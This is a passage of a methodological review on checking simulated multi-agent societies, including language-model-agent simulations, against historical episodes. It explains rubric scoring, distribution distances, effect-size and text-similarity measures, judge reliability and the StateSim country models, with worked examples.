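# Validating simulated multi-agent environments against historical cases: behavioural correspondence scores and their limits

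## What does it mean to check a simulated society against a real episode?

A simulated multi-agent environment is a computer model in which several agents act under shared rules and change a common state, such as a market price, the area under a crop or the list of countries at war. Social scientists have built such models since the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling showed how segregated neighbourhoods can result from many separate decisions about where to live. Researchers can rerun a simulated society under a different policy, which they cannot do with a real one, but it is hard to know whether the simulation behaves like the real society. One way to check is to use a historical case, a real episode with a good enough record for comparison. Researchers start the simulation from a similar situation and compare what the agents do with what people and institutions did. They often condense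 the result into a behavioural correspondence score, a number for how closely the two agree, though there is no single agreed formula for it.

In the older kind of model, programmers write the agents' behaviour as explicit rules. *Validating simulations of development outcomes in the Mekong region* (Smajgl, Ward and Egan, 2013) describes one such model, Mersim, whose agents are households. The team surveyed 5,000 real households and asked how each would respond to changes such as a large loss of income. The answers became rules for whether a household keeps or changes its livelihood and whether it stays or migrates. The program adds up each household's income week by week and calculates village poverty rates from the totals.

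In the newer kind of simulation, a large language model produces the decisions of each agent, called a language-model agent here, from a text prompt. Hua and colleagues built one such simulation, which is among the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg (2025) review in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. Each agent represents a country in a world war, has a national profile, and can take actions such as forming alliances and declaring war.

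### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification means checking that the code does what its designers intended. A bug in Mersim that let migrated households keep earning from their old fields would be a verification failure, and a programmer could find it without knowing anything about the Mekong. Calibration means setting a simulation's parameters, prompts or rules so that its output fits chosen data. Validation means checking whether the simulation represents its target well enough for a stated use. In *Verification and validation of simulation models*, a standard reference, Sargent (2012) distinguishes conceptual validation, which examines the theories and assumptions behind the model, from operational validation, which examines whether its output is accurate enough. A correspondence score belongs to operational validation because it compares outputs.

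Calibration and validation are easy to confuse because both compare a simulation with data. In calibration, a modeller adjusts the parameters until the output fits an episode, which shows mainly that the parameters can be made to fit it. The technique Sargent calls historical data validation addresses this by using part of the record to build the model and the rest, the held-out data, to test it. Predictive validation is stricter because the model has to forecast the system's behaviour before anyone compares the forecast with what happened.

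Sargent also wants the acceptable range of accuracy fixed before development starts, or very early in it. Without that range, there is no way to tell whether a score of 0.8 is a pass. Rejecting a valid model is the "model builder's risk" and accepting an invalid one is the "model user's risk", and Sargent holds that the user's risk in particular must stay small. A model is invalid if it is too inaccurate under even one set of conditions within its intended range, but success under many sets of conditions does not guarantee success under the next, so one well-matched episode is weak support for a general claim.

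### Agents and their environment

Every simulation of this kind combines agents with an environment, which sets the rules and incentives they act under, the information they receive, and the order in which they act. When the output disagrees with the historical record, the error may be in the agents or in the environment.

Sylvester and colleagues simulated how farmers divided land among five crops, using real weather data. *Verisimilitude in models and simulations* (2014) recounts that their simulated farmers maximised profit and that the model reproduced the historical record "rather poorly", both in land use and in the distribution of farm sizes. The modellers attributed the poor fit to the decision rule, inferring that real farmers wanted something other than maximum profit. They may well be right, and they did show that small changes to individual behaviour altered the aggregate result.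 But the poor fit alone doesn't establish this, because a model with the right motives could fit about as poorly if it left out something else, such as a limit on credit.

In the opposite case, an environment produces the right outcome almost regardless of who is in it. Gode and Sunder's (1993) *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* replaced human traders with programs that submitted random bids and offers, restricted only in that they could not trade at a loss. The markets were double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post prices, and they achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade. LiCalzi et al. note that human subjects in laboratory markets reach similar levels. If scored on market efficiency alone, this simulation would be an excellent match for human trading, even though its traders had no strategy.

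Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, raise this point against current work with language models. They argue that researchers tend to give agents personas, connect them in a network, let them exchange messages and treat the conversation as a society. Yet the same population can reach very different outcomes under different voting rules, moderation policies or recommendation algorithms. If a simulation leaves out such mechanisms, a researcher may attribute the platform's effects to the agents' sociability. Such a simulation also cannot properly represent some policies. Throttling misinformation works by changing what people see, so without a model of exposure, the researcher can only mention the policy in a prompt. This is a position paper and reports no experiment, but the random traders clearly demonstrate that an environment can produce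 most of an outcome.

### What a historical case offers as a yardstick

Researchers also commonly check simulations against two other standards. One is laboratory data on human subjects, which game theory and economics have in abundance. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such data can expose. In a game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose the numbers in between much less often than people do. The defect is visible because many people have played the same game under the same rules, which gives researchers a whole distribution to compare with.

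The other benchmark is the stylised fact, economists' term for a general statistical regularity such as the typical distribution of firm sizes. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007) describe stylised facts as the statistical properties of observed data that a modeller seeks to explain. They cover many firms or many years and contain little information about how any particular event unfolded.

Unlike these, a historical case has named actors, dates, messages, an order of events, and decisions that ruled out other decisions, so there is far more to compare. But it happened only once. Mersim contains random elements, so its builders ran it 200 times to get stable averages. Suppose that 20 out of 200 runs of some crisis simulation resemble the real crisis. The simulation may be poor, or the real crisis may have taken an unlikely turn that the simulation is right to make rare. We can't tell which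 from the record of a single episode.

A simulation can also be compared with a real episode at different levels: individual choices, the sequence of events or the aggregate outcome. In a simulated bank run, the individual choices are who withdrew money and when. The sequence is the order in which rumour, queues, official reassurance and closure occurred. The aggregate outcome is the sum withdrawn, or whether the bank survived. A match at one level does not guarantee a match at the others. The random traders reproduced the aggregate outcome, but their individual behaviour resembled no real person's. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish individual-level from collective-level alignment, and add that collective-level alignment often depends on whether the agents differ enough from one another. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) makes the comparison at the individual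 level, measuring simulated users against what the actual users did. Some errors appear only when agents interact. Larooij and Törnberg report that agents on a simulated Reddit followed early likes and dislikes as people do, but more strongly.

A simulation can match a real case on some measures and not on others. *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Moss, 2008) discusses an example, a model by Becu and colleagues of a small farming catchment in northern Thailand. Over 20 repetitions, the average shares of the different crops overlapped with the real shares, taken from remote-sensing maps, with 80 per cent accuracy. Simulated yields of rice, soybean and onion were at least 70 per cent accurate. A small group of wealthy, entrepreneurial farmers emerged, as had happened in the catchment. But the poor households in the simulation kept getting poorer, which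 the modellers thought less realistic, and this led them to reconsider the role of credit. The model could be good enough for someone studying crops but not for someone studying poverty, and the 80 per cent crop score does not reveal that limit.

### Validity for a particular use

Sargent's rule is that a model should be validated for a particular purpose, and that a model meant to answer several questions needs a separate validation for each. If the purpose is to explain an episode, the simulation's mechanism has to resemble the one that operated in it. A forecasting simulation can have the wrong mechanism as long as its predictions remain accurate for events the modeller had not seen. A simulation for training crisis managers needs believable pressures and consequences more than it needs the historical ending. A simulation for testing AI agents should be judged by how the environment responds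 to whatever the agents try, including actions no one tried in the original episode.

Researchers disagree about how far a match with the past can support a forecast. Moss places models on a spectrum from theory-driven to evidence-driven. At the theory-driven end, the modeller starts from economic theory and compares the output with data afterwards. Moss puts the "history-friendly" method near this end, even though it draws on detailed studies of a real industry, because standard economic assumptions still shape the model. The method also uses the evidence twice, first to pick starting conditions likely to generate the observed history and then to compare the simulated history with the actual one. Companion modelling, developed by a group of French researchers, is at the evidence-driven end. The people being modelled help to write the agents' rules and then judge the results.

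Moss argues against forecasting because social systems can be volatile. When people mostly follow routines, change course under strong stimuli, and influence some of their neighbours without copying all of them, models produce sudden upheavals at unpredictable times, as do real markets, water use and armed conflicts. An upheaval may also change how people behave afterwards, so a model that fitted the calm years before it may not fit the years that follow. Moss concludes that validation can help calibrate a model but cannot justify forecasts over any period long enough to include an upheaval. This limit applies to models validated against historical crises, because crises are volatile episodes of this kind. Such a model can still help explain an upheaval whose timing it could not have predicted.

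For Moss, a companion model matches well only if it represents how the participants see their world, and there may be no single objective process to recover. But participants can be mistaken. Mersim's results suggested that a scheme meant to shrink Chinese rubber plantations would expand them if it fully compensated farmers, because households on marginal land would start planting rubber to collect the money. Officials and other participants rejected the result, then accepted it once the modellers had explained the mechanism, and Smajgl and colleagues count their acceptance as validation. Yet agreement after an explanation may only show that the explanation was persuasive. The participants also said that other government payments had backfired in the same way, which is better evidence because it concerns events outside the model. Smajgl and colleagues say that comparison with historical events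 becomes important once the purpose is prediction.

### How studies with language-model agents validate themselves

Larooij and Törnberg searched the literature in March 2025 for studies in which several language-model agents interact and the stated aim is to reproduce human social behaviour. They found 35 and sorted the studies' validation methods into five types. Some studies had more than one main method, so the first column adds up to more than 35.

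| Method of validation | Studies using it as a main method | Studies using it as a supporting method |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement by experts, crowd-workers or language models | 12 | 2 |
| Resemblance to well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Comparison with data from real people | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with earlier models | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

Fifteen of the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed relied on subjective assessment alone, and 22 used it as their primary method. About half included some objective check against an outside source, a better record than older rule-based modelling often had. Larooij and Törnberg regard internal consistency as closer to verification than to validation, because a model can be stable and still be wrong. Their harshest criticism is of studies that use a language model to judge whether language-model output is plausible. Few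 studies compare their results with a historical record. Most comparisons with human data use social media posts or behavioural experiments, and the review's example from history is the world-war simulation.

Even an objective check may measure the wrong thing. If the purpose is to learn how a recommendation algorithm changes what people share, showing that the simulated posts read like real ones helps little. Most of the studies also relied on a single run, partly because of cost. At June 2025 prices, Larooij and Törnberg estimated that a modest run with 100 agents would cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest tier. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two parameters, ten times each, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000. With the stronger GPT-4.1, at $100 a run, the same test would cost $100,000. The review gives $500,000, which doesn't match its own prices.

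One person did all the coding for the review, and the field has changed since, though *ABSClaw* (November 2026) still lists validation among the persistent challenges. Wu and colleagues give a partly more encouraging picture. Of the 21 studies they examined, chosen from leading AI conferences and highly cited work, 20 had done at least some sensitivity analysis, meaning that they varied a prompt, a model or a parameter to see whether the result held. This seems at odds with a literature of single runs, but the samples differ, and a study that tries three prompts once each has done sensitivity analysis without repeating any run.

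The two reviews are closer on the comparison with human behaviour. Fourteen of the 21 studies had some human benchmark. All 14 checked whether the average behaviour matched, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those found their agents more alike than people are. This could matter a great deal for a historical case, because tipping points depend on differences between people. A panic, for example, may start with the few depositors who take fright sooner than everyone else.

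## How is a behavioural correspondence score calculated?

In an invented example, a provincial bank loses its depositors' confidence and suspends payments on the ninth day of a bank run, and a team simulates the episode with language-model agents. To score a simulation run, the team would probably use a rubric, a written list of behaviours to look for with rules for awarding points. A scorer applies the rubric to the run log, the record of what the agents did and how the environment changed, and a formula converts the points into one number. Other methods compare distributions, effects or texts instead of using a list. Whichever method the team picks, someone has to decide what counts as the same behaviour, and that decision can change the score substantially even if the simulation stays the same.

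### Building the rubric

The team first gathers its sources: the bank's ledgers, newspapers, letters to the central bank, perhaps a later inquiry. These limit what the rubric can test. If the ledgers survive but nobody wrote down what depositors told each other, the team can test withdrawals but not rumours. If two sources give different dates for an event, the team should settle the date before looking at any run. Otherwise it may favour the date that suits the simulation.

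The next step is to write the items to be scored. "Withdrawals pass 10 per cent of deposits by day 2" is a better item than "Depositors panic" because it specifies a quantity, a threshold and a time window. Two scorers could read the same log and disagree about whether depositors panicked. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a format that would suit a historical case, although it measures which of two conflicting values an AI agent favours. Each item has a source, a weight, a question and three descriptions of observable behaviour, worth 2, 1 and 0 points. The scorer only has to match what the agent did to one of the descriptions. Psychologists proofread every rubric and rewrote the unsound items.

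The time window allowed for a behaviour can affect the score as much as the behaviour itself. Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, simulated a year at a fictional software company with 15 agents. A language model turned each monthly or weekly plan into a checklist, and model judges decided which tasks the company had completed. With GPT-4o-mini making the agents' decisions, the company completed 71 per cent of its weekly tasks within the planned week, or 95 per cent if late completions are counted. Historical rubrics require the same choice of window. If a rubric for a nine-day bank run gives every item a nine-day window, it tests whether events happened but hardly tests when.

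The team then sets the weights, which should depend on the simulation's purpose. Someone studying how panic spreads between banks would give extra weight to what happened at the second bank. Weighting all items equally is also a choice, and so is the number of items on each subject, because three equally weighted items about queues give queues three times the influence that one item would.

Here is a finished rubric for the invented bank, scored on one run. An event earns half a point if it occurs no more than two days late or reaches at least half the required size.

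| What the record shows | Weight | What happened in the run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals pass 10% of deposits by day 2 | 2 | They pass 10% on day 2 | 1 |
| Large depositors withdraw earlier than small ones | 2 | They do | 1 |
| The central bank lends to the bank by day 4 | 2 | It lends on day 6 | 0.5 |
| The bank suspends payments by day 9 | 2 | It stays open | 0 |
| Queues form at more than one branch on day 1 | 1 | Queues form at three | 1 |
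| The directors publish a reassurance by day 2 | 1 | They do | 1 |
| Withdrawals rise the day after the reassurance | 1 | They rise | 1 |
| A second bank loses 5% of its deposits by day 7 | 1 | It loses 3% | 0.5 |
| A rival bank refuses a request for a loan by day 5 | 1 | The log contains no request | 0 |
| The government guarantees deposits by day 9 | 1 | It does nothing | 0 |

The usual formula is a weighted mean, where w is an item's weight and s its score:

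S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The four items with weight 2 contribute 2 × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) = 5 points. The other six contribute 3.5. The total is 8.5 out of a possible 14 points, which gives a score of 0.61.

### How much the scoring rules matter

A stricter team might give no marks for a near miss, scoring the same run 7/14 (0.50), while a more generous team might give full marks, scoring it 10/14 (0.71). The judges in Zhu and colleagues' simulated company had generous instructions, which allowed them to count a task as complete if partial work clearly contributed to it.

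The choice of weights can change the score just as much. With equal weights the run scores 0.60, close to its score under the team's weights. But if the team had doubled the weights of a different four items, the score could have been anywhere from 0.46 to 0.71.

The entry about the rival bank is also hard to score, because the simulated bank never asked for a loan and its rival had no chance to refuse. The team could count the item as a failure or drop it as untestable, which gives 8.5/13, or 0.65. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a choice can affect real results. The paper describes a simulation of everyday life and a set of measures in which a model judge rates, for instance, whether changes in a character's behaviour follow from earlier events. It also applies the measures to 159 short social interactions from SOTOPIA, an existing collection of simulated conversations.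 In some of these there was nothing to rate, and the software recorded a zero. Leaving those cases out raised the average consistency score from 48 to 58 out of 100.

The scorer also needs a log that contains the evidence. When Zhu and colleagues removed status summaries and lists of finished work from what their judges read, the measured completion rate fell by about 50 percentage points, even though the company had done the same work.

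So far the rubric only rewards events that are in the record, so a run could add a riot and a military coup without losing points. Penalty items fix this by subtracting points for events that did not happen. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), a benchmark of historical questions based on China's imperial examination, has about 27 criteria per question, some of which subtract points. It divides the total by the points available from the positive criteria. If the bank's rubric had a 2-point penalty for soldiers guarding the branches, and soldiers appeared in the run, the score would drop from 0.61 to 0.46. The team has to guess which false events a bad simulation might produce, because it cannot list everything that did not happen.

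Even with all these rules fixed, a score of 0.61 doesn't show which parts of the case the simulation reproduced. This run got the first two days right but missed the ending, because the simulated bank stayed open and the real one closed. Another run could start wrongly, end correctly and also score 0.61. Readers can distinguish the two runs only if the team publishes the item scores.

### Combining several runs

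Because agents behave differently from run to run, the team should score many runs and report the spread as well as the mean. A mean of 0.61 could come from twenty runs scoring about 0.61, or from ten at 0.30 and ten at 0.92. In the second case, the simulation produces two different courses of events, and the mean doesn't describe either of them.

The team has to score each run before averaging. Suppose the central bank lends on day 1 in half of the runs and on day 7 in the other half. The average, day 4, would earn full marks, even though half of the runs were three days late and should score zero. The team should also report every variant of the simulation that it tried, because the best of many variants tends to score well partly by luck.

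*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) makes a much shorter comparison. It simulates depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a regional bank in March 2023, using a language model to decide whether each depositor withdraws. The simulated banks failed in the order observed in reality, and uninsured depositors withdrew at much higher rates than insured ones, so the comparison is in effect a rubric with two items. The match is encouraging but easy to get, because three banks can fail in only six orders and a random guess would be right one time in six. The model also started with information about how healthy each bank was. Rajan and Ruaño call the work a proof of concept, not a calibrated forecast.

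### Distance between distributions

Some cases supply proportions instead of a list of events: how many people fled, hid or stayed put. Researchers can then measure the distance between the simulated proportions and the reference proportions. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(b) ln [P(b) / Q(b)]

P(b) is the share of simulated agents who showed behaviour b, and Q(b) is the share in the reference. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different, so a low number here means a close match.

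*Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations* (Wang, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to a simulated armed attack on a school with 80 civilian agents. In its reference distribution, 28 per cent of people run with the crowd, 26 per cent hide where they are, 12 per cent run and then hide, 12 per cent run alone, 12 per cent freeze and 10 per cent fight back. Without adjustment, the language-model agents almost always ran or hid.

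If the simulated shares were 40, 40, 10, 10, 0 and 0 per cent, the formula would give about 0.28. Freezing and fighting have a simulated share of zero, so they add nothing to the sum directly and affect it only through the surplus of agents who run or hide. Swapping P and Q makes the distance infinite, because the reference contains behaviours that the simulation never produces. Researchers usually avoid this by replacing each zero with a tiny number, but the result then depends partly on the number chosen. The distance is about 1.4 with one in ten thousand and about 2.4 with one in a million.

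This seems to have affected the published figures. Wang and colleagues define their gap from the simulation to the reference, as in the formula above. Since the smallest reference share is 10 per cent, that gap can never exceed ln 10, about 2.3, or 3.3 with logarithms to base 2. But they report an average of 4.61 before they adjusted the agents' personas and 0.20 afterwards. Most likely, they calculated the gap from the reference to the simulation instead and replaced the zeros with a small number. The agents probably did move much closer to the reference, but the 96 per cent fall may reflect the treatment of zeros as much as the change in the agents' behaviour.

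Total variation distance, which Wang and colleagues also report, is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. In the invented example it is 0.26, so about a quarter of the agents would have to behave differently for the distributions to match.

The score depends on how behaviours are categorised. If we merge the three kinds of running into one class, and combine hiding in place with freezing, the distance falls from 0.26 to 0.10 even though no agent behaves differently. Category choice matters in the same way for StateSim, a simulation that researchers compared with events in Thailand and Bangladesh.

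The score does not account for timing. In the school simulation, a language model read each agent's whole history and assigned it a single label, so a crowd that fled in the first minute could have the same distribution of labels as one that fled in the tenth. Two crowds led by different people could also have the same distribution. The method also needs many comparable actors. It can handle thousands of depositors, but a case that depends on one government's decision provides little data.

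A small distance also does not always mean that a simulation matches real events, because some reference distributions come from experts, and these may be sensible but are not records of what people did. The reference shares for the school were the frequencies that crisis-response experts said they would expect. Zhu and colleagues compared the division of work in their simulated company with a distribution that an expert had designed, and they present the result as a check on internal structure.

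### Direction and size of effects

Episodes are often interesting because of a difference, for example that uninsured depositors withdrew sooner than insured ones. A simulation can get the direction of an effect right and its size badly wrong, so it makes sense to score direction and size separately. HumanStudy-Bench does this for laboratory and survey research. It reconstructs 12 published studies, runs language-model agents through them as participants, and compares the resulting effects with the human ones.

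The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) concerns whether an effect exists and which way it points. For each statistical test, the benchmark estimates the probability that the human effect is positive, negative or absent, and does the same for the agents. The probabilities come from a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. In the simple case of an effect against no effect, with even odds beforehand, a Bayes factor of 9 becomes a probability of 9/10. The score is the chance that humans and agents are in the same state:

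PAS = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

If the human data give a 0.9 probability of a positive effect and a 0.1 probability of no effect, and the agents' data give 0.75 and 0.25, the score is (0.9 × 0.75) + (0.1 × 0.25) = 0.70.

Checking whether the human and agent results are both statistically significant would be easier, but *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the work, explains that this check is unstable because it treats studies with p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as opposites, although they are almost the same. The main formula in that version had only two states, effect and no effect. If humans and agents each showed an effect with probability 0.99 but in opposite directions, the two-state score would be 0.98, nearly perfect. The three-state formula in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues,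 2026) brings the score close to zero.

A middling PAS is hard to interpret. If the human study was too small to show whether an effect exists, the estimated probability of an effect may be 0.5. The two-state version of the score is then 0.5 whatever the agents do.

The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) concerns size. It takes the standardised effects from many tests and calculates Lin's concordance coefficient, a stricter relative of the correlation coefficient:

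ECS = 2ρσₐσₕ / [σₐ² + σₕ² + (μₐ − μₕ)²]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the agents' effects (a) and the human effects (h), and ρ is their correlation. An equivalent form is 1 − MSE/V, where MSE is the mean squared difference between the paired effects and V is the MSE expected if the two sets of effects were unrelated. Suppose three human effects are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the agents produce 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The correlation is 1 because each agent effect is double the human one, but the ECS is 0.36.

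Liu and colleagues tested ten models with four ways of setting up the agents, from no instructions to a detailed life story. Across the 40 combinations, PAS ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 and ECS from −0.01 to 0.29. The agents reached the human conclusion roughly half of the time, and their effect sizes had little relation to the human ones, a mismatch that PAS alone would not show.

A benchmark's score also depends on how it averages its tests. The first version of HumanStudy-Bench used a Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1 before averaging, while the current version uses an ordinary mean. For two tests with PAS values of 0.999 and 0.5, the ordinary mean is 0.75 and the Fisher method gives 0.97. Both versions average within each study before averaging across studies, so that a study with many hypotheses does not dominate.

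Not every score that claims to measure effect size does so. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, compare agents with published findings about privacy behaviour. For experiments, they divide the rate of a behaviour in one condition by its rate in the other, in the order that makes the published effect greater than 1. With r as the simulated ratio, the score out of 100 is:

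50r if r is between 0 and 1
50 + 50 × ln r / ln 100 if r is between 1 and 100

This formula doesn't include the size of the published effect. Suppose real people disclosed a secret 1.4 times as often on a casual website as on a formal one. A simulation that reproduced this exactly would score 54, one that exaggerated the ratio to 10 would score 75, and one that showed no effect would score 50. This makes the overall results hard to interpret, because the average for every model fell between 50 and 64. Li and colleagues did vary the tolerances in their other formulas by 25 per cent and found that the ranking of the models barely changed. This is a useful check on the formulas' settings, but it cannot reveal a problem with their shape.

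Both HumanStudy-Bench scores could be used on a historical case that offers several comparisons, such as between insured and uninsured depositors or between branches, but neither score accounts for the order of events. The benchmark's participants also mostly respond to set tasks, whereas depositors in a panic watch each other. Good scores on the 12 studies would therefore not show that a crowd of the same agents behaves like a real crowd.

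### Similarity of texts

When the record consists of speeches, letters or descriptions of decisions, researchers can compare texts directly. A text-embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that passages with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

*From Script to Stage* (2025) re-enacted the Cuban Missile Crisis with simulated agents and compared their actions with those of the American and Soviet leaders. It measured the similarity with an embedding model called Sentence-BERT and also had a language model judge it.

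Embeddings capture the subject of a passage better than its consequences. "The president orders a blockade of Cuba" and "The president rejects a blockade of Cuba" share a subject and nearly all of their words, so they are likely to get a high similarity score even though the decisions are opposites. Any two passages about the crisis will also be somewhat alike, so a score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong decision would have scored. If the researcher joins all the messages into one long text, most of the information about their order is lost. Comparing the texts day by day restores the timing, but a correct decision taken one day late may then count as a mismatch on both days.

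### How far can we trust the scorer?

A rubric score depends on the person or model that awards the points. The standard test is to have two scorers code the same runs independently and see how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, though, because two scorers who nearly always answer "yes" will agree often without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

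Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each scorer uses each answer. Suppose two scorers agree on 85 per cent of items, and each marks about 82 per cent of items as present. By chance, they would both mark an item "present" 67 per cent of the time and "absent" 3 per cent of the time, for a total expected agreement of 70 per cent. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, which means the scorers achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

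When nearly every item has the same answer, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can sharply lower Cohen's kappa. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which describes a simulation of legal witnesses, therefore reports two alternatives for lopsided categories: prevalence-adjusted kappa, which is 2pₒ − 1 for yes-or-no items, and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. On the example above, they give 0.70 and 0.79, compared with 0.50 for Cohen's kappa, so an agreement figure means little unless we know which coefficient it is. The study's procedure has other strengths. The human scorers used the same definitions as the model judge and did not see its scores, and where the two agreed poorly, the study does not treat the results as validated evidence.

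Pooling scores across dimensions can also make a model judge look more reliable than it is. *Sentipolis* (2026), a simulation of agents with emotions, reports a pooled Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, of 0.825 between human and model scorers, but the highest alpha on any single dimension was 0.732. Pooling can raise the figure because some dimensions get much higher marks than others, and scorers agree about that even when they disagree about individual cases. On one dimension, violations were so rare that the agreement figure was uninformative.

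Model judges have known biases, several of which matter for simulations built from language models:

- They favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used items that a computer program could check, so there was no room for taste. When an answer failed an item, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it themselves. On a medical benchmark with more subjective items, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. A vote among five models from different families reduced the bias without removing it.
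- They respond to the layout of the rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that models prefer score options at particular places in the list. Shuffling the options a few times and averaging the results reduces the error for most models.
- They avoid the ends of a scale, a tendency that *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) measured in clinical scoring. On the bank's rubric, such a judge would hand out too many half points, which helps bad runs and hurts good ones.
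- They react to wording. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, small changes to a rubric's phrasing can change a safety judge's verdict on the same behaviour. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) adds a preference for long answers to the list of biases that earlier studies have found.

Self-preference is a worry for simulations because the agents and the judge often run on the same model. In the E2Sim study, GPT-5.6 Luna both generated and scored all the simulated lives. This may do little harm to Gong and colleagues' comparisons between simulations, since the same model generated them all, but it could still raise every score.

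For their simulated company, Zhu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for the model judge over 100 repeated samples. This high value suggests that the verdicts were not random. But they do not say which two scorers the kappa compares, and "repeated" suggests that the judge scored the same material twice. If so, the figure measures the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy, because a judge that always mistook a plan for a finished task would still agree with itself.

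Human reviewers checked a random 10 per cent of the verdicts on completed tasks, and the team planned to redo the whole evaluation if the reviewers disagreed with more than 10 per cent of those. In a separate exercise, a model labelled sensitive passages in company documents, and three experts checked 500 samples. The team left an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of wrong labels in place. These checks support the labelling, but they can't be used to judge whether the simulated company behaves like a real one, because the company is invented and has no record to compare with.

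Labelling errors affect the final score. The model that sorted the agents in the school simulation into six classes matched the human consensus 89 per cent of the time, so it may have misclassified about nine of the 80 agents in a typical run. Scattered mistakes may largely cancel out, but if the model often mistakes freezing for hiding, it will shift the distribution towards hiding in every run.

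### Testing the judge on planted errors

A judge can also be consistent because it gives everything the same mark. Gong and colleagues adapted SOTOPIA's evaluator, running on GPT-4.1, to score five simulations of the same ten people over 60 days. It gave all ten characters in all five simulations 9 out of 10 for believability, although it had only partial evidence for doing so. Yet by another of their measures, 74 per cent of the characters' actions in the simplest simulation were near-repeats of earlier ones, compared with 22 per cent in E2Sim. A consistency test might well have missed this problem, because the evaluator could have given the same scores when rerun.

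To check their own judge, Gong and colleagues take some episodes in which characters work together and make a corrupted copy of each. The six kinds of corruption are an unrelated response, a step taken before the step it depends on, a forgotten commitment, a matter closed too early, a mechanical overreaction and a mechanical failure to react. The judge scores both versions, and the Perturbation Win Rate is the share of pairs in which the original scores higher. Ties count as failures. To keep one long storyline from dominating, they average the results within each storyline, then across storylines for each kind of corruption, and finally across the kinds.

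The win rate was 0.896 on the simplest of the 60-day simulations and averaged 0.950 on the 87 SOTOPIA episodes where the test was possible. A judge that guessed would get 0.5 at best, so this one clearly detects most of the planted errors. The average could still hide poor performance on one kind of corruption. If all six kinds counted towards the 0.896 and the judge detected five of them every time, its win rate on the sixth could be as low as 0.38. Planted errors may also be easier to detect than the errors a simulation makes by itself.

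Gong and colleagues note that the test checks the judge, not the simulation. The judge's scores measure whether the simulated events are coherent, without comparing them with real people's lives. A simulated bank run could be coherent even if the bank stays open in the simulation and closed in reality. The test also doesn't show that the judge agrees with human scorers. For the run with the 0.896 win rate, the entry for human agreement is "N/A".

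## How closely did StateSim match events in Thailand and Bangladesh?

StateSim simulates whole countries. A team at the University of Pennsylvania began building it in the early 2000s, long before language-model agents, and compared it with real events at several levels, from coups down to the decisions of a single leader. The fullest account is Bharathy and Silverman's *Holistically Evaluating Agent Based Social System Models* (2012). The match they report ranges from close to very poor, depending on the measure.

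### The agents and the experts who described them

Each country model has a few dozen detailed agents, which represent named leaders, ministers and typical followers. The agents belong to factions that compete for resources. The Thai model's factions include the military, the bureaucracy, the royal family, the rural poor and urban elite of the Buddhist majority, and moderate and radical Muslims in the south. The Bangladeshi model has the military, the two main political parties and the people of the Chittagong Hill Tracts, a minority that once fought for separation.

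An agent's character is a tree of weighted values that covers its short-term goals, standards of behaviour and long-term preferences. When an agent considers an action, the program works out which values the action would satisfy or violate, given the current situation and the agent's relationship with the action's target. It converts the result into simulated emotions and adds them up to get the action's utility. The agent then picks the action with the highest utility, so a leader who weights power heavily and human life lightly will order a crackdown more readily than a leader with the opposite weights.

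The weights come mainly from country experts, who spend about 12 hours on a web questionnaire for each country. One question asks where a leader falls on a scale from 1 (strictly avoids endangering non-combatants) to 7 (can do things that hurt them). In the paper's example, the formula (3 − 1)/(7 − 1) converts an answer of 3 into a weight of 0.33 for sensitivity to life and 0.67 for insensitivity. These weights appear to be reversed, since 3 is nearer the sensitive end. The error may be only in the printed example, but if it is also in the software, every leader's weights for sensitivity and insensitivity to life would be the reverse of what the expert reported.

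The team checked a sample of the answers against databases, news reports and other experts. To counter confirmation bias, it gave evidence that contradicted a proposed weight 20 times as much influence as evidence that supported it.

### From simulated quarrels to predicted rebellions

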